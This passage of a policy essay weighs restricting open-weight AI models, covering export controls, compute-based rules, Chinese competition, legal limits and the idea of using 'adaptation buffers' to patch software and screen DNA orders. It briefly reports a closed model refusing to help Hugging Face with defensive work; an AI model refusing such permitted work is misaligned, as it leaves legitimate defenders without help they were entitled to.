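A government can have a rented model switched off within hours, as the June order showed, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right places in the supply chain. A company that waits can always publish the weights later. This is a strong argument for delay, especially for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, but it is much weaker when attackers can already download several other models with that ability.

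Opponents of restriction worry that it would leave large companies in control. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise rules that judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. Large companies can afford the reporting, secure buildings and outside evaluations that such rules require, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't. The rules also miss small specialised systems, such as the models Ukraine's army runs on modest hardware, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Gupta and Reddie instead propose testing what systems can do. Such tests would cover small systems, but if they were expensive, large companies would still have an advantage.

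Restriction can hurt defenders as well, as Hugging Face found when a closed model refused to help it. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone else.

American restrictions would have limited reach, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. According to an article in War on the Rocks, unpredictable interruptions to American models push customers towards Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Generous and colleagues judged in 2025 that preventing access to AI's insights "seems impossible at the moment". They considered safeguards, efforts to stop weapons spreading, and stockpiles of countermeasures, but said they had found no satisfactory response.

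There are also legal obstacles to regulating open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

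### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that governments concentrate on "adaptation buffers". A buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost everyone. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as the capability got cheaper. She proposes using the buffer to prepare, for example by fixing software or improving the screening of DNA orders.

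Whether this works depends on how long preparation takes. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 was released. That is enough time to write and install a patch for a known flaw, but not for a large company like Equifax to replace its old systems. Defenders also lost 19 days of that time to the export-control order, although they may still have had the slightly older Mythos Preview.

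In biology, the buffer might be longer, because an attacker needs a laboratory and practical skill as well as a model. But some preparations also take longer, and nobody can finish a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. Companies that make DNA could start screening orders properly within a few months, and governments could begin paying for better outbreak monitoring without waiting to see what the next model can do.
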